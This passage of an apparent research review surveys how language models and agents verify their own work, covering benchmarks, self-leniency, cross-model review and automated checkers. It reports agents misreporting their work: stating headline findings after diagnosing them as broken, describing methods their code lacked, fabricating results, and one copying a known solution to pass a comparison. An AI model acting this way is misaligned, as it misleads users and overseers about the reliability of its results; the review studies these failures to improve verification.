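In all five experiments, a program or a judge model ran the checks. The reward depended on how the solution looked or behaved, not on whether the model being trained had checked anything itself.

Suppose a trainer rewards payroll figures that imply plausible pay per person, and the true payroll is $22.5 million for 300 staff. One attempt produces the right figures immediately. Another first produces $225 million, divides by 300, rejects $750,000 per person as absurd, and finds the extra zero. A third also produces $225 million but reports 3,000 staff, which gives a plausible $75,000 each. All three pass the ratio test and earn the same reward, although only the second contains a sanity check and the third does what the model did with the electric field.

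Rewarding visible checks would probably not solve this. Vo and colleagues rewarded visible reasoning steps and got more steps but no more right answers. A model could similarly learn to add "the units are consistent" to every solution. It seems safer to reward what a check achieves, as training on right-or-wrong verdicts does.

None of the five studies measured whether the trained models checked their work more often or caught more errors. They mainly measured accuracy, which rises whether a model makes fewer mistakes or catches more of them. The difference matters when the input contains a mistake. A model trained to write solutions that obey the laws of physics may still accept a misplaced decimal point in a table, because nothing in its training rewarded it for questioning an input. Testing models on planted errors before and after training would distinguish catching mistakes from avoiding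 them.

RLAWM also comes closest to training on order-of-magnitude and ratio tests. Its check on the ball's speed is a ratio test, and its checkers can include one test of whether the final answer has the right sign and a broadly plausible size. But the trainer's software builds those tests with access to the reference solution, so the model never has to predict a plausible answer itself. A trainer could require this by asking the model for a range before it solves the problem and rewarding narrower ranges more, provided they contain the true answer.

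## What agents do with checks during long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a spreadsheet. It decides what to check, reads the result and chooses whether to fix anything before it reports. Yang and Wang's engineering tests showed that a model can point out a flaw and still mark the problem "solved" in the same answer. The record of a longer task can also show what the agent did between finding a flaw and delivering the result.

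### Errors that pass and errors that stay

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that work through a command line. Each agent attempted the 89 computing tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times. Language models read the records and marked where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the benchmark's official tests to find out whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it.

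In one attempt, GLM-5.2 had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first version contained a faulty step and did not compile. The agent read the error message, changed the step and compiled the proof successfully. The agent chose the test and interpreted the result, but this was not a pure self-check because the compiler supplied information the model didn't have.

| | Average of ten agents | Range |
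|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| Check exposed an error, if the solution was wrong | 61.4% | 49–72% |
| Solution was wrong, if the check exposed an error | 92.7% | 85–99% |
| Solution was right, if the check exposed no error | 51.5% | 30–67% |
| Final solution was right, if the check had correctly exposed an error | 49.4% | 24–76% |

Almost half of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were wrong. One reason is that some checks were very narrow. For example, just listing a file to confirm that it existed counted as a check, which passed if the file was there.

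The other reason is that only 32% of first solutions were right. Passing the checks multiplied a solution's odds of being right by about 2.3. If only 5% of the solutions had been wrong, about 98% of those that passed the same checks would have been correct, but only about a quarter of the error signals would have pointed to wrong solutions.

Stronger agents did not catch a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 caught 50% and repaired 75% of those, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B caught 70% and repaired 24% of those. This fits the earlier evidence that stronger models make subtler mistakes, which also means the agents were not tested on the same errors.

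The repair rate depends on whether agents notice an error and can fix it, as well as on whether they act on a check. Luo and colleagues counted an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first. Other agents may have noticed the error and tried to fix it, but lacked the skill. The repair rate correlated at 0.98 with final accuracy across the ten agents, but agents that program better would do well on both, and every successful repair also raises final accuracy.

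Work after the first complete solution still raised average accuracy from 32% to 57%. In Kang and colleagues' study, reasoning models gained only a few points by rechecking maths answers. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but feedback from running a program probably explains some of the gap.

### A faulty number on its way to the abstract

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents, each a language model combined with the software that runs it, on 100 research tasks based on published papers. Each agent had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, write a report and then review it. Another AI agent then compared the reports with the code, data and logs behind them.

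In one task, an agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast heating and cooling loads better than a neural network. It downloaded real energy data, kept the later data for testing and trained both models. The neural network reached an R² of 0.076. R² is the share of the variation that the forecasts explain, so a model that always predicts the average scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The agent noted that such networks typically score above 0.6, so it had an expectation to check the result against.

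The simple model beat the baseline network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was correct, but beating a network that has learned almost nothing is no evidence that the simple model is good. In its review, the agent recognised this and called the baseline almost certainly broken and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a comparison with a naive forecast that repeats the last value, but it did neither and opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

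The final figure would probably have passed a sanity check, because a 22.4% improvement is plausible. The warning sign was an earlier number, which the agent had checked correctly.

Fei and colleagues found the same pattern in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), where the agent diagnosed a critical problem during its review and then reported its conclusion without revising it. The figure counts runs, so an agent that fixed nine problems and left one would count the same as an agent that fixed none. It therefore doesn't show how often agents act on a particular finding, but it does imply that the agent left a critical problem in place in at least 82.5% of the runs where it found one.

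The count depends on the judging agent, which agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs. But the researchers give no separate agreement figure for this pattern, and they have less confidence in the group of patterns it belongs to. The agents also had limited time and tokens, and the review came last, so some may have had little left for repairs. Asking for a review may also encourage a model to write criticism. Even so, the forecasting agent should have added the one line of code if it still had room.

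Many reports also contradicted files the agent had written. In 72% of runs, the report described a method that the code didn't implement. Made-up results were less common and varied more between agents, from 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 to 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-max. Comparing the report with the files would expose many of these errors and require no new knowledge.

### Carrying on after a failed test

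Testing whether a check changes what an agent does next calls for two versions of the same task, one in which the check passes and one in which it fails. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs from industrial quality-control projects and tests 13 models on a total of 97 tasks.

One kind of check is whether the gauge that measures a product is precise enough. Under the industry's rules, the gauge's own variation may be at most 30% of the variation in the study, and the gauge must be able to distinguish at least five categories. If it fails either requirement, any analysis of its measurements is invalid, even if the agent's calculations are correct, and the agent should stop or try another approach.

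In the paired tasks, the models made the right decision 92% of the time when the check passed (interval 86% to 97%) and 19% of the time when it failed (interval 8% to 30%). Because each pair puts the decision at the same point in the same project, differences in task difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap.

The models made 548 wrong decisions after a condition had failed. Peng and colleagues traced what came before each one:

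| What the agent did before the wrong decision | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reported the correct value of the check | 201 |
| Reported a wrong value | 111 |
| Reported a value that pointed to the other decision | 101 |
| Never calculated the value | 82 |
| Did not report a value | 51 |
| Reported a value that the scorer could not verify | 2 |

The 201 decisions in the top row are the best evidence of a failure to act, and in 174 of them the failed check appears in the record before the forbidden analysis. Most of the other errors began earlier, for example with a miscalculated check. Even when they had the right value, the models stopped or changed course in only 71 of 272 cases.

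This scoring is strict because it counts an agent as wrong for running a forbidden analysis, even if the agent left the result out of its report. Certified quality experts therefore examined a sample of reports from 11 of the models without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence in their reports at 47% of the failed checks they reached (interval 31% to 61%). Of 32 sampled cases in which the agent took the wrong route, 17 led to an invalid conclusion or recommendation. In the other 15, the agent withheld the invalid figure or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

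The experts also found overclaiming in 30% of the sampled reports where the check had passed and the agent was right to continue. Some of the 47% may therefore reflect a general habit of overclaiming rather than a failure to respond to a check.

An agent might continue after a failed check because it treats stopping as failure. Peng and colleagues tested this by telling the models that a justified stop counts as completion and that invalid work earns no credit. GPT-6-Astra's accuracy after failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy after passed checks fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23% after failed checks, and 12 of the 13 models remained below 50%.

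In a follow-up on 32 tasks, instructions that stated the conditions for each analysis raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy after failed checks by 25 points, to 44%, with almost no loss elsewhere. The same instructions made GPT-6-Astra stop when it should have continued, which lowered its accuracy after passed checks by 42 points, and they brought no clear gain.

Three OpenAI models did much better on a small set of genetics tasks with detailed instructions, deciding correctly after 62 of 72 failed checks. Nine of their ten errors followed a correctly calculated check. The subject, instructions and data access controls all differed from those in the industrial tasks, so it isn't clear which of these differences helped.

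### Real data and noise

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tests a whole analysis, whereas the checks so far test a number or a condition within one. The researchers run the analysis on data with any real pattern removed. They shuffle each column of a table separately, which breaks every link between the columns. An agent that looks for a relationship in the shuffled table should find none, so the researchers know what result to expect there without knowing the answer for the real data.

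The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed the real and the shuffled version of each dataset 100 times, with small changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as irrelevant extra columns or a user who says the answer is probably yes.

A "yes" had to pass two tests. The average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the answers on real data had to differ enough from those on shuffled data. The second test uses the overlap between the two distributions of answers,

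overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx,

which is 0 if they are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. The researchers set the limit at 0.2.

Five datasets passed both tests and five failed both. The remaining one, about student–teacher ratios in schools, passed on its average answer of 55.8 but failed on its overlap of 0.28, which was above the limit of 0.2. A dataset on mortgage lending had a slightly lower average, 53.5, but passed both tests because its overlap was 0.10. The overlap limit is a matter of choice, and the schools dataset would have passed at 0.3.

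For the five datasets that failed both tests, the agent's average answer was "no", so it did not usually find patterns that weren't there. Relying on one run is risky, though, because at least one run gave a "yes" for every dataset, including the six where the full set of runs did not support that answer. When the agent found a relationship in shuffled data, it had sometimes misunderstood statistical significance, and sometimes tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

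Repeating an analysis was a much better test of how stable its conclusion was than asking an agent. A supervising agent read each analysis and predicted how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual share at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

Some of the variation comes from the questions themselves. Among 29 human analyses, 76% supported the claim that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, compared with 86% of the agent's analyses. Rewolinski and colleagues tested mainly one agent, on published datasets that it may have seen in training. Their method needs about 200 runs per question, although most classifications settled after about five runs on the real data.

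### Books that balance and are still wrong

Bookkeeping has more identity checks than most work, because accounts have to agree with one another and with outside records. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and recording invoices for invented companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each.

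Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Completely correct work was much rarer. Each model attempted every task eight times. Muse Spark 1.1 got the most tasks fully right at least once (21.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol got the most fully right all eight times (2.6%). These scores are low partly because the researchers selected material on which three earlier models had scored badly.

In one practice task, two figures agreed but were both wrong. A law firm sometimes pays costs that it will recover from a client, and it should record these as an asset instead of an expense. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check the firm's list of such payments against its main accounts. Both showed a balance of zero, and the model reported that they agreed. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an expense, so both balances left out that money.

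The model had found the bills for those fees but never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover them. According to Benchek and colleagues, it also took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting. The accounts themselves shared the error, and calculating the expected figure from the bills and the agreement with the client would have revealed it.

Errors can also build up from month to month. In 2025, the AI research group Penrose had models keep a real software company's books for a year and compared the results with an accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose as finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% after the first month, but later were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models recorded some transactions before they understood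 them, then struggled to correct the mistakes and eventually stopped trying. Comparing this month with last month is unlikely to expose an error that is already in the opening balance.

A model could also make the books balance by inventing an entry for the difference. Public Accountant does not say whether any model in the Penrose test did this, but Fei and colleagues describe agents that got a matching number without doing the work. One agent was supposed to learn from training data how to solve a type of equation. Instead, it found the exact solution to one equation in the accompanying notes and submitted that without reading the data. The submission's error was close to zero, so it would have passed a comparison with the true answer.

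The accounting tests also show how task difficulty can distort conclusions about agents' effort. Raising the spending limit from $1 to $50 a task increased Claude Fable 5's score from 11.8% to 55.2%, mostly because $1 buys very little of that model's work. Yet under any one limit, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, because harder tasks take more work and still produce more errors. Task difficulty could also explain at least part of the earlier finding that accuracy is lower when self-corrections are longer.

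Tools seem to matter less. A second software setup, designed to resemble a real accounting deployment, raised scores by an average of only 1.2 points. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and found none that failed mainly because of a mistake in using tools. In seven of the 74, the model worked out a correct intermediate result and then dropped or contradicted it.

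### Training agents on their own first attempts

Luo and colleagues also tried to train agents to check and repair their work. Usually, a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one through a whole task. It therefore learns to check the stronger model's first solutions, which may contain different mistakes from its own. In Luo and colleagues' method, the weaker model wrote the first solution, then GLM-5.2 checked it and fixed any errors. The researchers kept the runs that ended in a correct solution and trained the weaker model to imitate only GLM-5.2's part.

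| Model | Tasks solved before training | After imitating whole solutions | After imitating checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Both methods used the same training tasks. On a separate test of fixing software bugs, imitating whole solutions lowered the three models' scores by 6 to 26 points, while the new method changed them by −2 to +4 points. Kumar and colleagues had similarly found that models need to practise on their own current mistakes.

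Better checking accounts for only part of the improvement. The average gain was 12.7 points, of which 5.5 came from better first solutions and 7.2 from what the agents did afterwards. The main results don't separate catching more errors from repairing more of them, so the training may have made the agents better at fixing errors but not at finding them. The method also depends on automatic tests to select the successful runs, and few business reports come with such tests.

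## Self-checks compared with outside review

To test whether a model is lenient toward its own mistakes, researchers need to have several models judge the same wrong answers. Comparing how many of their own errors the models catch isn't enough, because one model may be a stricter judge and another may make more obvious mistakes.

### Leniency towards a model's own errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open-weight models that accept images. The models answered questions about medical images, such as where in the body a finding is. Each model then judged all 20,394 wrong answers, its own included, for a total of 122,364 judgements. The prompt did not reveal which model had written an answer, and each judgement was made in a fresh conversation.

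On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Part of this is general leniency, and some models' mistakes may be more convincing than others'. A statistical analysis controlled for both effects and estimated, as an odds ratio, how much more lenient models were when judging their own answers.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers and catches the other 40%. The odds of acceptance are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With the smallest odds ratio in the study, 2.32, the odds for the model's own wrong answers would be 1.5 × 2.32 = 3.48, so it would accept 78% of them and catch 22%. With the largest, 8.53, it would accept 93% and catch 7%.

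A model might also favour its own answers when they are right. To test this, Jin and colleagues had the models judge another 1,200 answers, half of them right. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often each model accepted its own answers than other models'.

| Model | Odds ratio for own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
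|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 2.32 | 19 | 5 |
| Phi-4 | 2.37 | 6 | 13 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.17 | 14 | 13 |
| HuatuoGPT | 4.36 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 | 5.38 | 36 | 10 |
| MedGemma | 8.53 | 13 | 14 |

The average preference was about 18 points for wrong answers and 10 for right ones, so more than half of the leniency may be a general bias toward the model's own answers. That bias still lets errors through, although it also reduces false alarms. The figures for individual models are too imprecise to rank them. The cause is unknown. The models may have missed the same error both when answering and when checking, or they may have responded to a familiar style.

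When the model started again without seeing its first answer, only 8% of 1,503 wrong answers became right, and about three quarters of the second attempts repeated the original error or were compatible with it. So the auditor's rule of forming an expectation independently doesn't help much if the same model forms it from the same evidence.

A narrower question worked better. If the first answer puts a lesion in the left lung and the second puts it in the right, the model writes a neutral question about which side the lesion is on. A fresh copy of the model answers that question from the image without seeing either answer, and another copy decides which answer the observation supports. Judging from the paper's averages, this raised the catch rate from 27% to 60%, but also the false alarm rate from 16% to 38%. The equivalent for a payroll figure would be to ask how many staff the document lists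 instead of whether the total is right.

### Review by a different model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checks with outside checks on text problems, using 37 models and nine sets of questions. It measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept answering until the checker accepted an answer. For example, if 60% of a model's answers are right, but 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

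Gains were smallest when models checked themselves, larger when they checked other models from the same family, and usually largest when they checked a different family. Gains also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Newer models gained almost nothing from self-checks, perhaps because they already check while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, compared with 1% or 2% for two older families.

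This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of outside review. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from checking itself, but as an outside checker it also reviews work by weaker models, which has more room for improvement. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by having every model judge the same wrong answers.

*Hard2Verify* shows how much a model's ability to catch an error depends on which model made it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models in 2025, wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. Experts marked each of the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions, and the three models then judged the same steps. The mistakes all occurred naturally.

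Gemini was worst at catching its own errors, as the leniency theory predicts. But GPT-5 was also worse at catching Gemini's errors than its own, and Claude's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch. Gemini also raised more false alarms when checking other models' solutions, wrongly rejecting up to 15% of another model's correct steps, compared with about 7% of its own.

The checker's ability also mattered greatly. The average of accuracy on right steps and accuracy on wrong steps was 87% for GPT-5, 83% for Gemini, 71% for Claude and 54% for the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing would score 50%. Weak checkers approved almost everything, so a weak outside checker may be less useful than a strong model checking itself.

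Letting gpt-oss-20b reason longer during a check raised its score on a related measure from 60 to 71, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks barely changed the score.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its independence. Reviews by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash were no better than Claude's. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw output, and Song had to discard one run because its origin was uncertain.

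An outside reviewer also has to check the numbers, and may not do so when asked only for a review. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on papers with 145 verified errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. In ordinary reviews, they detected between 1% and 36% of contradictory numbers, depending on the model and on whether it could see the figures. Neither model noticed a reversed trend.

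### Disagreement as a warning sign

If two models disagree about a number, at least one of them is wrong, and you don't need the right answer to notice that. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found a cheap way to measure disagreement. A second model reads the first model's answer, and a program records the probability that the second model would have given to each token. The warning score is

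exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the second model's probability for token t. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10. If both probabilities are 0.9, it is about 1.1. In one example, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability, so the score is high.

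A good warning score is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for a random score. The advantage was small on school maths, at 62% to 58%.

Having the second model solve the maths problem and comparing the final answers did much better, at 90%, but this requires a whole new solution. The second model was also often far more capable, which helped. In one pairing, the first model solved 37% of the problems and the second solved 90%, so when they disagreed, the first was usually wrong. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

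Disagreement can't reveal an error that both models make. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the score did worse than chance, at 42%, while the first model's own uncertainty reached 85%. Song cites Kim and colleagues' (2025) analysis of more than 350 models, which found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance explains part of this, because most of the questions were multiple-choice, and two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. But more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

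Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a number is right than it seems. This is especially true of rough estimates, where even models from different companies tend to err in the same direction.

### Combining many weak checkers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that avoids some of this by using many checkers and giving some more weight than others. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and 33 open models scored every answer. Weaver combined the scores into an estimated probability that each answer was right, then picked the answer with the highest estimate. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions.

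| Way of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Self-check by the model that wrote the answers | 66.9% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked checkers | 69.1% |
| Most common of the 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

A perfect checker would gain 23.5 points over taking the first answer. Weaver gained 19.3 points and the plain average gained less than one point, so most of Weaver's gain depended on its weights.

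Weaver sets its checkers' weights mostly from how often they agree, along with known answers to about 1% of the questions. As a simplified example, suppose checkers A and B give the same verdict on 74% of answers, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If each checker is better than chance, equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and makes mistakes unrelated to the others', then their accuracies must be 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. The system can then give A's verdict the most weight without comparing any of A's verdicts with known answers.

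A calculation that treats agreement among checkers as a sign of accuracy goes wrong if the checkers share mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional checker helped less than the one before, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. As in Han's theory of correlated checks, adding checkers cannot remove an error they all make.

Weaver's task is also easier than reviewing a report. Weaver succeeds if any right answer among the 100 gets the top score, whereas a report usually contains one figure and the reviewer has to decide whether it is wrong. The method also takes a lot of computing, since running 33 checkers on 100 answers means 3,300 checks per question. The researchers trained a small model to imitate the combined scores, which kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by up to 99.97%. But they trained and tested it on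 questions from the same sets, so a new subject might need new training.

### A program that checks equations as the model writes

A calculator doesn't share a language model's habits, which makes it a good reviewer of arithmetic. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a system that checks a model's equations while the model is still writing:

1. The model writes its solution in ordinary text and formulas.
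2. A program picks out each finished equation. It skips definitions, such as x = θ/A, and conditions to solve, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, because these don't claim that two known expressions are equal.
3. Algebra software calculates both sides. If they contain variables, it tries several values.
4. If the sides match, or the software can't evaluate them, the model carries on undisturbed.
5. If they differ, the program stops the model and deletes anything written after the faulty equation. It then adds a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that the line is wrong and that the sides come to, say, −0.193 and 0.140. The model continues from there.

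The model gets at most three such corrections per problem, and none of them includes the right answer. The system resembles the "Wait" experiments, except that "Wait" appears only when a calculation has failed.

The researchers tested three open-weight models on 2,700 problems in symbolic maths, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Accuracy without the checker | Accuracy with it | Answers interrupted |
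|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the corrections made answers 6% to 7% longer. Accuracy rose only among answers where the checker found a fault, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the improvement.

The gains were limited because the checker missed some errors and the models didn't always fix the ones it found. Depending on the model, the checker found a fault in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it, and the models then reached the right answer in 21% to 51% of those cases. Pointing out a slip doesn't teach a model the method, so it helps most when the model already knows it. Qwen3-30B gained most on problems that it could already solve some of the time.

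The checker flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers when only 38% were wrong, so it also interrupted some answers that would have ended correctly. In some of these, the model may have made a real slip that it would have fixed later. Others were probably false alarms. For example, the equation √(x² + 2x + 1) = x + 1 is true if x is positive but false if x is −3. The checker doesn't use the text of the problem, so it can flag this equation even when the problem specifies that x is positive.

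Checking the model's arithmetic cannot catch a misread problem, a wrong premise or an unsuitable method. If the model misreads 300 staff as 3,000, its payroll multiplication can still be correct and pass the check. Catching this error requires going back to the document that gives the number of staff.

### Tying a figure to its source

A model can also look up the right figure and then copy it wrongly. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to prevent readers from mistaking such a figure for a checked one. The software that displays the answer does the check, so the model cannot influence the result.

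Suppose a user asks about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. The World Bank's database returns a record with an identifier, the country, the year and the value, 5.69201612823412%. The model writes its answer and puts the figure inside a tag with the record's identifier. Before the answer appears, the display software looks up the record and compares its value with the model's figure. The software adds a visible mark if they match and a warning if they don't. A number without a tag gets no mark. The model can't produce the mark by typing a tick or the word "verified", because the software ignores both.

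How closely the values must match is a policy choice, much like an auditor's threshold. A figure of 5.69% gets a warning under a policy that requires an exact match, but passes under one that allows rounding to two decimal places. A policy that allows rounding to a whole percentage would also accept 6%, even though Solatorio's example of a harmful error is a model that says 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. A drug dose might need an exact match, while a news article could allow "about 6%".

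The mark guarantees only that a figure matches a record, and the record may be wrong. The model may also tag a sentence about 2024 with the record for 2023. The figure would still match, although a reader who opened the record's details could see the year. Ratios and totals that the model calculates have no record to match. Solatorio suggests extending the method to them by having a program recalculate them from tagged figures, which would make the method more useful for financial reports.

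AI research agents may run dozens of experiments and then report a number from the wrong one. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) therefore recommends checking which run produced a number, rather than whether the number appears somewhere in the files. Its deliberately cautious automatic checker certified 23% of the claims in a test sample, and more than 90% of those certifications were correct. Most of the other claims were also traceable, so a missing certificate was a reason to look further rather than evidence of an error.

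### Human reviewers

People can notice faults that no rule covers. In one olympiad solution in *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. An open model with 36 billion parameters approved the step, but the human experts rejected it. However, the experts needed more than 500 hours, including repeated reviews, to check 200 solutions, an average of more than two and a half hours each.

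It makes sense to let automated checks handle the easy cases and send the rest to people, as *Beyond fabrication* recommends. With its checker, people would still have to review 77% of the claims. A certificate shows only that a number came from the right experiment, so someone still has to judge whether the experiment was sound.

People may become less careful once a model or program has checked a figure, and this could cancel out the benefit of the check. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 errors, and a reviewer working alone catches 60, leaving 40. Now suppose a model checks the reports first and removes 30 errors. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40% of the remaining 70, 42 errors are left, slightly more than without the model's check. The reviewer would have to catch at least 43% for the model's check to help.

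Research on automation gives some reason to expect that people will review figures less carefully once a model has checked them. *Beyond fabrication* cites papers from 2004 and 2010 on people's overreliance on automated output, and one from 2015 on people rejecting a useful system after seeing it make a mistake. Solatorio worries that readers will take a mark on one number as a guarantee of the whole answer, but leaves the effect on readers to future work. Neither paper measured how carefully people review figures that a model has checked.

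Ideally, studies would measure what reviewers do as well as what they believe. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares user studies of AI errors, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. An accountant could doubt a figure, fail to check it and use it anyway. A suitable experiment would give accountants reports with known errors, tell half the accountants that a model had already checked the figures, and compare what share of the errors each group caught and how long each spent. The reports should include errors that the model made and then missed in its own check, since human reviewers most need to find those.

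### Reviewers compared

The costs in this table come from the studies above where they report them.

| Reviewer | Errors it tends to catch | Errors it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | Slips, and answers that a separate, easier method can test | Misreadings, gaps in knowledge and other mistakes it would repeat | At least one more model call |
| A different model | Some mistakes peculiar to the first model | Mistakes common to both, and subtle errors if the reviewer is weaker | At least one more call, often to a more expensive model |
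| Many models with weighted votes | Errors that the more reliable checkers recognise | Hard cases in which most of the checkers share a bias | 3,300 checks per question in Weaver, or far less computing with a small model trained for the task |
| A program that tests equations | Wrong arithmetic and algebra | Wrong inputs, unsuitable methods and claims made in words | About 25 milliseconds per check and 6% to 7% more text, plus the work of writing the rules |
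| A trusted data source | Misquoted figures | Errors in the source, records for the wrong year or item, and calculated figures | Little computing, but it needs a structured database and a model that tags its figures |
| A human expert | Unsupported steps and wrong assumptions | Errors they have no time to look for, and perhaps errors in figures that seem already checked | At least two and a half hours per olympiad solution |
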